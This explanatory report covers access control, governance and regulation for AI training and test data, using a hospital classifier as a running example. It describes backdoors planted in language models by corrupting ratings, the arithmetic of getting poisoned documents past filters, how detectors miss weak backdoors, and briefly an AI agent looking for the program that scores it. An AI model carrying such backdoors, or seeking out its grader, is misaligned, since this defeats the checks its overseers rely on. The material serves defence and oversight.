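Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and one page in FineWeb, a filtered dataset. The total is more than 250, but the documents were not written to teach a model one hidden behaviour, so such a small number probably does little harm.

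### Feedback and text from other models

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes two experiments on corrupting people's ratings of a language model's answers. With one common training method, an attacker had to corrupt about 5 per cent of the ratings to plant a phrase that made the model ignore its safety training. With a method that needs less computing power, corrupting 0.5 per cent was enough to cause harmful behaviour.

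The hospital's classifier may respond differently, but one person can still supply a small share of the corrections. If radiologists send 20,000 a month, 0.5 per cent is only 100. The group therefore needs the same account limits and second opinions for corrections as for its labellers' work.

Text from another model may carry over problems from that model's training data or instructions. Developers sometimes have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. If a developer records the model, version and prompt behind each document, they can find and remove all the affected documents if the model later turns out to be compromised, though the record will not expose false claims.

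### Can a buyer check the finished model instead?

Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the data and models it gets from outside. TrojAI focused on finding backdoors in finished models, which a buyer can examine without seeing the training data.

In one test on language models, the four best detectors perfectly separated clean models from those with backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. When the programme's testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. Even after a detector finds a backdoor, nobody yet knows how to be sure of removing it completely without damaging the model.

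Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and the programme's detectors found no coordinated attack among models in public collections. This is somewhat reassuring, but detectors that perform poorly on unreliable backdoors could also miss real ones.

### Are ordinary security controls enough?

In *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a report for the US think tank Atlantic Council, Sherman (2025) argues that many risks to AI data are ordinary data risks, so organisations can use existing standards for access control, encryption and monitoring. Sherman makes an exception for poisoning and backdoors, which call for other measures such as data filtering. For example, access controls can protect text collected from the web against later tampering, but they cannot show whether it was poisoned before collection.

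The first part of the argument fits the evidence on theft and leaks. The Mercor breach began with a compromised software package, which could also have happened to a company unconnected to AI.

The exception for poisoning is too broad, because ordinary controls stop some of it. A hash check blocks split-view poisoning if the first copy was good, and narrow permissions limit how many labels a dishonest employee can change. Sherman accepts that access controls help once data is in the organisation's store, but the report's summary says these controls would not appropriately mitigate poisoning.

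Sherman is right that these controls cannot help with a web page that was poisoned from the start. Current filters may not help much either. If an attack needs n poisoned documents and a filter lets through a fraction s of them, the attacker has to submit about n/s. An attack that needs 250 documents would take about 267 submissions at the 93.6 per cent pass rate of Poison Fountain's code. A filter that stopped 90 per cent would raise the number to 2,500, which is still manageable for someone with automated posting software. Much better filters would have to check whether claims are true and code works, which takes far more effort than checking the format. The NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor".

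Choosing sources carefully may help more. The NSA suggests trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker has to control many of them. But this would also discard rare pictures, and one attacker can own several sites. The NSA advises organisations that cannot check web data properly not to use it for now. The hospital group can easily follow that advice because its scans come from known hospitals, but the developer of a large language model would have to give up most of its training text.

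### What can a buyer of data demand?

The hospital group can negotiate a contract with a labelling firm, but not with every website. Sherman recommends contractual security requirements, independent audits and background checks on freelance labellers. The NSA suggests asking for a formal certificate that the data is free from known compromised material, though a supplier that had never checked its data could sign one in good faith.

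The table shows what more specific terms could achieve if the firm is dishonest, or if it is honest but someone has hacked it.

| Contract term | Dishonest firm | Hacked firm |
|---|---|---|
| Signed deliveries | Prove who supplied the bad labels, but do not prevent them | Reveal changes after signing, unless the intruder has the signing key |
| Named staff | Help little, because the firm can invent names or share accounts | Make an unknown account stand out, but not a stolen one |
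| Separate storage for each client | Does almost nothing, because the firm can open every store | Can limit a theft to one client's data, if each store has its own keys |
| Breach notice | Does nothing if the firm hides what it did | Tells the group which deliveries to set aside, once the firm notices the breach |
| Audit rights | Discourage fraud and may uncover it, especially without advance warning | May find weak security before an intruder does, or traces of the intruder afterwards |

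Naming staff is more useful when the firm is honest but one employee is not. If every label carries the name of the person who set it, the group can have the dishonest employee's 10,000 scans relabelled and keep the other labels.

The breach clause in a data supplier's contract should cover altered data as well as stolen data, and set a deadline for notifying the organisation. Mercor's letter to the experts affected by its breach is dated almost three months after the intruder's access ended. During a delay that long, the organisation could train a model on altered labels.

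The group could also have the firm's labellers work in the group's own data store. Its permissions and logs would then apply, and an intruder at the firm would find no stored scans to steal. This would not stop a dishonest labeller or someone with a stolen password.

None of these terms shows whether the labels are right, so the group should test them itself. It can mix in scans that its own radiologists have already diagnosed, without telling the labellers which ones they are. Suppose a labeller deliberately mislabels 250 of 10,000 scans, and 100 randomly chosen scans in the batch are hidden checks. The chance that at least one check comes back with a deliberately wrong label is about

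1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 92 per cent

On average, though, only two or three of the checks would have such a label, and an honest labeller might make as many mistakes. So the group should look at what the wrong answers have in common. If they all involve urgent scans from the same hospital's scanner, the group can have more of that scanner's images relabelled.

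## How does access control depend on data governance and other controls?

Before the data engineer can set permissions on the scans, someone has to decide who should have access to them. Data governance includes this decision, as well as deciding who answers for a dataset, what people may use it for and how long the organisation keeps it. *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection* (Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues, 2023), a draft guide for NIST, distinguishes governance from data management, which puts the decisions into practice. Access control is part of data management.

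The hospital group cannot set sensible permissions on a folder of scans that nobody has listed, classified or taken responsibility for. Governance also depends on access control, because a rule that only one project may use a certain hospital's scans does nothing if every data scientist can open them.

NIST (2024) reported that some organisations leave it unclear who is responsible for what, while others have well-developed governance but keep their privacy, security and AI specialists apart. This came from informal feedback, so it doesn't show how common either problem is. NIST is writing guidance to bring the three fields together, called the *Data Governance and Management (DGM) Profile*. The profile had reached its second round of working sessions by May 2026, but a month later it still had no date for a first draft.

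### Who decides, and who carries it out?

The data owner is the person who is accountable for a dataset and decides who may use it and for what. The data custodian stores the dataset and carries out the owner's decisions. According to George Mason University's *Data Governance Glossary* (2026), a custodian can be one person or a team. In the hospital group, the head of radiology could own the training scans, with the data engineer's team as custodian.

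This is a form of separation of duties. The head of radiology decides who gets access but cannot change permissions, which is the engineers' job. An engineer could still grant access without approval, so someone has to compare the store's permissions with the owner's approvals from time to time.

The owner and custodian also need help. Newhouse and colleagues suggest adding compliance staff, who know which laws and contracts apply. SUNY Plattsburgh, a US college, lets its data owners appoint stewards to look after data quality, and has a committee for questions that involve several departments.

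The test set should have a different owner, such as the leader of the evaluation team. A head of radiology who has promised the hospitals a working model by spring should not also decide who may see the test answers.

### Catalogue, class and retention

A data catalogue lists an organisation's datasets. For each one, the hospital group would record its location, origin, owner, sensitivity class, permitted uses and deletion date. OWASP recommends adding training, validation and test data to the list of assets that security staff already protect, because the usual security standard does not explicitly mention development systems.

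The sensitivity class determines how strictly the group must protect the data. Newhouse and colleagues warn that a class called "sensitive data" is usually too vague, because many kinds of data are sensitive for different reasons. A class such as "protected health information" can have precise rules, although finer classes take more work to assign. In one of their examples, a class requires encryption, a check for tampering, access for one group only and storage for at least two years. (They call the marks that record a class "labels", but these have nothing to do with the "urgent" and "not urgent" labels on scans.)

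A dataset that belongs to several classes generally has to meet the requirements of all of them, but those requirements may conflict. For example, one class might require the group to delete patients' scans after five years, while another requires it to keep the evidence behind a medical model for ten. The owner and the compliance staff then have to decide which rule applies, because the custodian cannot configure both.

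The marks need protection too. If the store sets permissions automatically by class, someone who changes a folder's mark from "patient record" to "public" can open it to everyone without editing its permissions directly. Newhouse and colleagues therefore recommend controlling and logging changes to classes. They also recommend reclassifying data received from another organisation and recording its original class.

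Software can do some of the classifying. In *Data Classification Practices*, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026) used commercial tools to classify 25,884 synthetic files, including patient records. This is weak evidence that such tools would find the hospital's forgotten copies, because the team told the tools where to look. The project also left out checking for errors and protecting the files afterwards.

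One of the tools, made by Trellix, graded each file low, medium or high by the number of sensitive items in it. It labelled files with health records "Health Info Low". Disclosing even one diagnosis can harm a patient, so the hospital group should not use this kind of count to decide who may open a file.

Retention rules need a minimum and a maximum period. The group should keep the dataset version used for each model at least as long as the model is in use, in case it has to investigate or retrain the model. It could delete working copies after 30 days. But nobody in the group has a standing right to delete data, so unless two people approve a deletion task each month, the scans will stay in the store past the deletion date listed in the catalogue.

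### One request, from catalogue to job change

Suppose Ruth, a data scientist, wants 40,000 scans to train a model that finds broken ribs. The catalogue lists suitable scans and their owner. If the scans weren't listed, she would probably ask a colleague for a copy, and the owner might never hear about the project.

The entry classifies the scans as "identifiable patient record", so Ruth has to work in the secure research environment. If nobody had classified them, the store would have applied its default settings, and defaults that suit ordinary office files might have let her download the scans to a laptop.

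The compliance staff then check whether the group may lawfully use the scans for this purpose. One hospital supplied 6,000 of them on the condition that the group use them only to sort urgent cases, so Ruth can have the other 34,000. NIST's draft Cybersecurity AI Profile, published in December 2025, points out that requirements such as use agreements and patients' consent continue to apply as the data moves, and an inventory can record them. If the staff skipped this check, the group might discover the condition after training and have to retrain without those scans.

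Next, the head of radiology asks whether Ruth needs the patients' names and dates of birth. She doesn't, so the approval covers a version without them. A custodian deciding alone might not know which details matter for finding broken ribs, and handing over everything would be easiest.

The custodian gives Ruth and her project's training job permission to read that version and nothing else. This step can fail if a hurried engineer instead adds Ruth to an existing "research" group that can open every scan in the store, or if the approval sits in somebody's inbox for three weeks until Ruth borrows a colleague's password.

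The permission and the project's copy of the scans both expire after six months. If the permission had no expiry date, Ruth or anyone who stole her password could still use her account to reach the data long after she had finished.

From the first day, the store logs what Ruth's account does. *SAFE-AI*, a guide to assessing the security of AI systems (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), suggests recording at least the time, the account and the kind of action. If some of the scans later appeared online, the group would need this log to tell whether her account had opened them.

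A log shows that Ruth read the scans, but not why. She could use them for a different model, and the store would receive the same requests. The group can make this harder by letting Ruth open only a few hundred scans at a time and reserving bulk access for the training job, which runs only code that a colleague has reviewed.

Every three months, the head of radiology checks whether Ruth still needs access. If her project is cancelled after two months, she loses access at the first review instead of three months later.

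In the fourth month Ruth moves to the evaluation team, and her new manager requests the permissions for her new job. If nobody removes her old permissions, she can work on the training data and also help correct the test labels, which the group's separation of duties was supposed to prevent. Job changes like hers are easier to miss than departures because the employee still needs an account.

### Which other processes does access control rely on?

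**Identity management** keeps the list of people and programs and their current roles. The data store needs this list to identify Ruth and detect that she has moved. In return, the store's permissions show which accounts still have access, including some that no longer belong to anyone. Service accounts are easy to forget because they belong to programs, which don't leave the organisation as employees do. NIST's draft calls for a human to be responsible for an AI system's actions, so the group could tie the coding agent's account to a named employee and reassign it when that person leaves.

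**Change management** means reviewing and recording changes to code and settings. The store uses these records to check which versions of the cleaning and training programs have passed review, and change management relies on permissions to stop anyone from running other versions. It should also alert the custodian when a change creates new data. For example, if a revised script saves 50,000 cropped scans to a temporary folder, those scans are a new dataset with no owner or class.

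Kressel and colleagues list questions for assessors about requests for changes to computers and software, and about the approval of changes to models, but they leave the training-data column empty in both places. An assessor who followed the list closely might never ask who approves a change to the scans' labels.

**Monitoring** relies on permissions to show what each account is supposed to do. Reading 34,000 scans in an hour is alarming if a labeller does it, although it is normal for a training job. Monitoring also reveals permissions that nobody has used for months, which the custodian can then remove. NIST's draft suggests sorting network traffic by whether it comes from staff, routine programs, AI tools or outside, which is much easier if AI agents have their own accounts.

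The custodian learns from **supplier management** when the labelling firm's contract ends and what the firm may do with the scans. If the firm later has a breach, the store's logs show which scans it has seen. The group can close the firm's accounts in its own store, but an organisation loses control of data once it has passed that data to another, as Newhouse and colleagues note in their 2026 guide.

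**Incident response** depends on the logs and the catalogue to identify which datasets, models and people a breach affects, and on being able to remove access quickly. If someone steals a labeller's password, the custodian should suspend the account at once and tell the owner afterwards, since a mistaken suspension usually wastes only a few hours' work. LiteLLM's staff never revoked the published key behind its second breach. NIST also suggests including data suppliers in incident plans, particularly to help detect poisoning.

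**Model approval** is the decision to put a model into use. The approvers need to know which dataset versions the training job read and whether the developers could see the test labels. Approvers who look only at accuracy could pass Ruth's model even if she had trained it on the 6,000 forbidden scans. Once they approve the model, the custodian must protect it too, with its own list of permitted users.

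**Internal audit** checks the other processes. The auditors need to read permissions, approvals and logs, but rarely the scans themselves. They give the custodian a list of accounts with unapproved access. They should not report to the data owner, because they are checking the owner's decisions.

### What can an auditor measure?

Kressel and colleagues suggest asking which groups can reach the training data and whether any of them has more access than it needs. Their guide includes sample answers with blanks for the details. Staff can fill in the blanks honestly but incorrectly, so an auditor should compare their answers with the permissions set in the data store.

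Some checks produce numbers that an auditor can follow from year to year:

| Measure | What it shows | What it fails to show |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets without a named owner | Data for which nobody can properly approve access | Owners who approve everything; datasets missing from the catalogue |
| Accounts with write access to each dataset | How many accounts can change records directly | People who can edit the training code or give themselves access |
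| Permissions with no matching approval | Cases where the custodian bypassed the owner | Approvals given for a bad reason |
| Days to remove a leaver's rights | How quickly news of a departure reaches the custodian | Staff who changed jobs; copies the leaver kept |
| Reviews completed on time | Whether someone signed the reviews | Whether that person read them |
| Datasets past their deletion date | Retention rules that nobody has carried out | Unlisted copies; models trained on the data |

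The average delay in closing accounts can be short even when one account stays open for months. Suppose 50 people leave in a year, and the custodian closes 49 of their accounts on the day they leave but overlooks the last for 300 days. The average delay is six days, the same as if every account had stayed open for six. The auditor should also ask how long the longest delay was and whether anyone used the account during it.

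Completed access reviews can be misleading, because a manager who confirms 400 permissions in an hour spends only about nine seconds on each. The auditor could test whether managers are checking by adding a few permissions for invented employees, using accounts that nobody can log in to.

Any of these numbers can also improve without access control improving once managers have a target to meet. A team told to reduce its accounts with write access could replace five people's accounts with one shared account. The log would then no longer show which of them had changed a label.

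### Should outsiders be able to inspect the data?

Everything so far relies on people inside the organisation, who may not look for problems or may not want to find them. The best-known case of outsiders finding a problem involves LAION-5B, a public list of five billion image links. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported finding 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset. 404 Media reported that outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

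The researchers could do this because LAION had published the whole index. Their report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, describes how they compared hashes with those of known abuse images and searched for entries similar to ones they had already found. They and their partners reported the original links to law enforcement, according to Fortune (2023).

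The suspected images made up about one in 1.5 million entries, so a random sample of 100,000 entries would have had only a 6 per cent chance of including at least one. Outside access is therefore much more useful if researchers can search the complete dataset.

Open data also allows scrutiny by people nobody would have thought to invite. David Thiel, who worked on the study, told Tech Policy Press that an outside party had noticed suspicious content in the dataset and approached Stanford after failing to get anyone to act. If only invited reviewers had been given access, that party might never have seen the index. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) calls the case an extreme example of a wider problem, which is that AI developers often lack clear records of their training material or do not share them. A private dataset could contain similar images without any outsider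 knowing.

However, anyone who downloaded the same index also got links to illegal images. The day before the report came out, LAION said it was taking its datasets down. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reports that LAION later republished LAION-5B with thousands of links removed. LAION could not remove those links from copies that people already had.

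With controlled access, vetted researchers could search the complete dataset inside a secure research environment. For medical scans, this is the only reasonable kind of outside access, since publishing them would expose the patients. The weakness of controlled access is that the organisation chooses the researchers and can restrict their questions, as OpenAI did when outside reviewers investigated its agents in 2026. An independent body could choose the researchers instead, though the organisation would still have to give them access.

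The case for openness is stronger for material that is already public, because keeping the index secret does not remove the images from the web. A developer should still compare the images with lists of known abuse material before publishing anything. This check would miss abuse images that are not on those lists, so outsiders could still find some.

The hospital group could publish its catalogue entry without the scans. Outsiders would learn how many scans came from each hospital, which age groups they covered and how the firm labelled them, and might notice that the dataset included hardly any children. The group would have to combine small categories, because an entry for one patient with a rare disease at a small hospital could identify that patient. It should also publish the data owner's contact details and a deadline for replying to complaints. The person who first noticed the problem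 in LAION-5B could already see the data but needed someone to act on the warning.

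## What do laws and standards require?

The hospital group sets most of its data rules itself, but the law imposes others, and regulators can fine the group for breaking those legal rules. A voluntary standard sets out requirements that an organisation can choose to meet, and official advice is weaker still. But a contract can make a standard or official advice binding on whoever signs it, so the group could require its labelling firm to follow either.

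The most detailed texts on access to training data are voluntary. The binding ones leave most of the details to the organisation.

### NIST SP 800-218A

The sentence from Booth and colleagues on protecting all training and testing data is task PS.1.2 in NIST SP 800-218A, advice that NIST published in July 2024. The publication adds AI-specific tasks to NIST's general framework for secure software development. PS.1.2 is one of them, because the framework had no separate task for protecting such data.

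PS.1.2 covers both unauthorised access and modification. NIST gives the task high priority, meaning "critically important for AI model development security compared to other tasks", although organisations may set their own priorities. The task's only recommendation is to monitor the data continuously.

Booth and colleagues give more specific advice on model weights. They recommend storing the weights separately from the data, applying least privilege, and choosing further measures such as encryption, digital signatures and approval by several people. A developer could sensibly apply the same measures to datasets, but PS.1.2 does not list them.

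Other tasks partly fill this gap. PO.5.1 recommends keeping sensitive data in approved environments and applying least privilege to training pipelines. PW.3.1, also high priority, calls for checking data for signs of poisoning and tampering before using it for training or testing. PW.3.2 calls for tracking where data came from and recording which data has no known origin.

The publication covers the cybersecurity of training data but not "the rest of the data governance and management life cycle". A developer therefore learns from it that unauthorised people must not open a dataset, but not who should grant authorisation. The publication also formally covers only generative AI and very large general-purpose models, which excludes the hospital's classifier, although the group could still use most of the tasks.

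In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that led to SP 800-218A. NIST's web page for the *Secure Software Development Framework*, updated in April 2026, still listed the publication as final, and NIST does not appear to have revised it.

*Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft published in December 2025, would update the general framework, however. NIST planned to finish it by 31 March 2026, but two weeks after that date its web page still listed version 1.1 as the final one. The draft's two new practices concern continuous improvement and reliable software updates, so they would add nothing on access to datasets.

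### The joint guidance of May 2025

The NSA wrote its advice with two other US agencies and agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand. The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, and recommends ten steps.

Three of the steps matter most for access control. An organisation should classify its data by sensitivity and use the classes to decide on encryption and access controls. It should sign its datasets using a method designed to withstand quantum computers. Its append-only database should also be signed and should record where the data came from, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data".

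This is more practical than PS.1.2, because an engineer can check whether a signature or a log exists. It is more useful for finding out who changed the data than for deciding who should be able to change it. The step on classification gives no example of a class or of the people who should have access to it.

The agencies also list security concerns for each stage of an AI system's life. They include access controls for data collection and deployment. For testing, they include checking the data's integrity but not restricting who can read it. An organisation that followed the list could protect its test set from tampering and still let its data scientists study the answers.

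### ETSI EN 304 223

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a voluntary standard from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. It covers deep neural networks in general, so it applies to the hospital's classifier as well as to a chatbot. It excludes systems that academics build only for research.

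In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation that claims to meet the standard must do whatever follows "shall", but no law requires it to make that claim.

Provision 5.2.1-4 is the most direct. Under it, developers, system operators, data custodians and end-users "shall protect sensitive data, such as ...". It is rare in naming test data, but unlike PS.1.2 it does not mention modification. Someone who changes a file has normally had access to it, so a generous reading could cover tampering too. Provision 5.2.1-2 helps by requiring version control and tools to authenticate and secure AI assets.

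ETSI's provision 5.2.2-1 requires developers and system operators to review how their organisation controls access and to find "appropriate measures" for securing their data, models and training pipelines. A company could meet this requirement with one meeting and a short report, since ETSI does not define "appropriate".

Provision 5.2.2-3 is stricter. Developers must create dedicated development environments, with technical controls that enforce separation and least privilege. Unless the data is public, "training data shall only be present in the training and development environments". The data scientist who saved 20,000 scans to an ordinary project folder would have broken this rule. But the provision doesn't mention test data, which ideally should not be in the development environment.

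ETSI also requires developers to keep an audit trail of how they manage their datasets. For public training data, they have to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI recommends recording at least the web address and the time of download. These records would help developers find out whether they had downloaded a page while an attacker controlled it.

ETSI's "data custodian" both controls permissions and sets the policies for using the data, while the hospital group splits those jobs between an owner and a custodian. A company that copied ETSI's definition into its job descriptions could accidentally give one person the power both to approve access and to grant it.

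### NIST's control overlays

NIST SP 800-53 is the US government's catalogue of security controls. An overlay picks the controls that matter for a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST is writing a series of overlays for AI, which it says organisations are not required to use.

In the newest text, a discussion draft from January 2026, NIST (2026) outlines an overlay for predictive AI, meaning models that classify or forecast, as the hospital's does. Its two examples are predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft by mid-2026 and finish the series in 2027.

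NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed no newer overlay in early December 2026. NIST had renamed the project in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The outline explains some controls and only lists others as candidates:

| Purpose | Controls with AI guidance | Controls proposed so far only by name |
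|---|---|---|
| Access | AC-06, least privilege | AC-03, enforcing access decisions |
| Change | CM-02, recording the approved configuration; CM-04, analysing a change's effects | CM-03, approving changes; CM-05, restricting who can make them |
| Integrity and monitoring | SI-04(02), automated monitoring | SI-07, detecting unauthorised changes to software and information |

AC-06 is the most useful control for datasets. It applies least privilege to services and AI agents as well as people. NIST suggests giving each training pipeline its own identity and restricting service accounts to specific datasets.

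The controls that would most directly limit who can change a dataset are all in the right-hand column. Separation of duties (AC-05 in the catalogue) is missing from both columns. NIST assumes that organisations already apply the catalogue's standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance, which includes AC-05. That assumption is reasonable for office systems, but many organisations will not realise that the people who train a model and the people who test it need separate permissions. A further overlay for AI developers might fill this gap, but NIST has not yet published a draft.

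### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and sets detailed duties for "high-risk" systems. The hospital's model would probably be high-risk if the group used it in the EU, because software that influences diagnosis or treatment usually counts as a medical device that an outside body has to approve.

These duties are binding law, but most do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 for many systems and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The European Parliament approved a postponement in June 2026, and *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June. The new date for standalone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), while AI in regulated products has until 2028.

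The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the amendments as simplifying the Act while keeping its main provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) agrees that little has changed but sees this as a failure. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and writes that the EU mainly gave itself more time.

Article 10, as adopted in 2024, covers data governance and explicitly applies to training, validation and testing datasets. Developers must manage the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, as well as possible biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

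None of this directly limits who can read or change an ordinary dataset. The article does so only for sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, that a developer uses to find and correct bias. Suppose the hospital group wants to know whether its model misses more urgent cases among patients of one ethnic group. Article 10(5) lets it use their ethnicity for this if:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work;
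- the group limits re-use and applies strong security measures, such as replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, with "strict controls and documentation of the access";
- no other party receives the data or can open it;
- the group deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it had to use this data.

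These are the clearest access rules in the Act. They would bar the labelling firm from the ethnicity data and require a log of every employee who opened it. But if the group deletes the data after correcting one model, as the rules require, it cannot easily check whether the next model has the same bias.

Article 10(5) also does not give general permission to train on sensitive data. The scans themselves are health data, so the group needs a separate legal basis for training on them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the bias rules to a new Article 4a and extending them to more organisations, so anyone relying on them should check the latest consolidated text for their current number and wording.

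**Article 15** requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Developers must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but the article does not specify which ones. The hospital group could cite its permissions, signed datasets and hidden checks on labellers.

The same paragraph of Article 15 begins with attacks by "unauthorised third parties". That phrase does not describe a dishonest labeller very well, because a labeller has permission to set labels. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so a cautious developer should assume that it covers insiders too.

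Article 15 also requires developers to state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Deleting 50 difficult scans from the test set would make that statement misleading, but the article's list of attacks includes tampering with training data and not with test data.

To show that they comply, developers must describe their datasets, labelling and tests in technical documentation, with dated and signed test reports. Regulators can also demand access to the training, validation and testing data when they need it. The hospital's permission table has no row for an inspector, so the group would have to create a temporary read-only account and protect the test set from use by anyone else.

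Developers of general-purpose language models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of the most powerful models must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Act has no equivalent of Article 10's dataset rules for general-purpose models.

### The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already binds anyone who trains on personal data in the EU. Under Article 5, organisations must collect such data only for specified purposes, use no more than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. They must also ensure "appropriate security", including protection against unauthorised use and accidental loss or damage, and be able to demonstrate that they comply.

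Article 32 requires security to match the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular tests of whether the measures work. A hospital group with a million patients' scans therefore has to do much more than a shop with a mailing list, though the law does not specify how much more.

The GDPR protects the integrity of personal data as well as its confidentiality. If an intruder changes "urgent" to "not urgent" on an identifiable patient's scan, the change is a personal data breach even if nobody copies the scan. The group responsible for the scan normally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR does not cover truly anonymous data, so tampering with anonymous scans would not violate it.

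Article 32 also says that people with access to the data may use it only on the organisation's instructions. This rule applies to "any natural person", meaning a human being, so it does not cover a coding agent. The hospital group has to control the agent under the article's general duty of security.

The EU may loosen its data protection rules. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that on 21 October 2026 EU member states agreed on a joint negotiating position that would make personal data more available for AI training. The GDPR stays as it is until the EU adopts an amendment.

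### How do the texts compare?

| Text and status | Read access | Write access | Test data named? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booth and colleagues, SP 800-218A (advice) | Prevent unauthorised access; monitor confidentiality unless the data is public | Prevent unauthorised changes; monitor integrity | Yes | Suggests statements confirming a dataset's integrity and origin |
| NSA and partners (advice) | Controls based on the data's class | Signed revisions in an append-only record | Only in general terms | Signed record of changes; suppliers' certificates |
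| ETSI, EN 304 223 (voluntary standard) | Prevent unauthorised access; keep private training data in its own environments | Version control and checks on data | Yes | Audit trail; sources of public training data |
| NIST, overlay outline (draft advice) | Least privilege for people and programs | Change controls proposed by name only | Not in its text on least privilege | Logging proposed by name only |
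| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 (binding; dates in 2027 and 2028) | Strict rules only for sensitive data used to correct bias | Measures against poisoning "where appropriate" | Yes, in Article 10 | Technical documentation; access records for the sensitive data |
| GDPR, Articles 5 and 32 (binding now) | Security that matches the risk, for personal data | The same | No | Ability to demonstrate compliance |

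Much of what these texts require depends on the word "unauthorised", and each organisation decides whom it authorises. If the hospital group gave every employee permission to open the test set, no employee's access would be unauthorised. The group would have followed the wording of ETSI's provision 5.2.1-4 without protecting the test set. Least privilege partly solves this, since most employees plainly don't need the test set. But a data scientist can always argue that seeing the model's mistakes would help to fix them.

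None of the texts requires an organisation to keep test answers from the people who build the model, or limits how many times they may run the test. The AI Act comes closest, because it defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, and a test is hardly independent if the developers have tuned the model to it. A regulator could build on that definition, but Article 10 contains no rule about tuning to the test.

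NIST's draft overlay is the clearest text on AI agents because it names them. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 requires that when an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, its permissions be "only provided as required for functionality". This would cover a coding agent that connects to the data store. Neither text covers agents that pass information to one another, or an agent that looks for the program that scores it. SP 800-218A makes one relevant recommendation, to store reward models (the models that grade answers during training) separately from other models and data.

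There are good reasons to leave these rules vague. The number of records needed for a backdoor varies with the model and the trigger, so a legal limit on changes per account could be wrong within a year. A small clinic and a large AI developer also need different equipment. These reasons apply much less to test sets. A rule that people who build a model may not read its test answers would suit both the clinic and the developer, and an auditor could check compliance in an afternoon.
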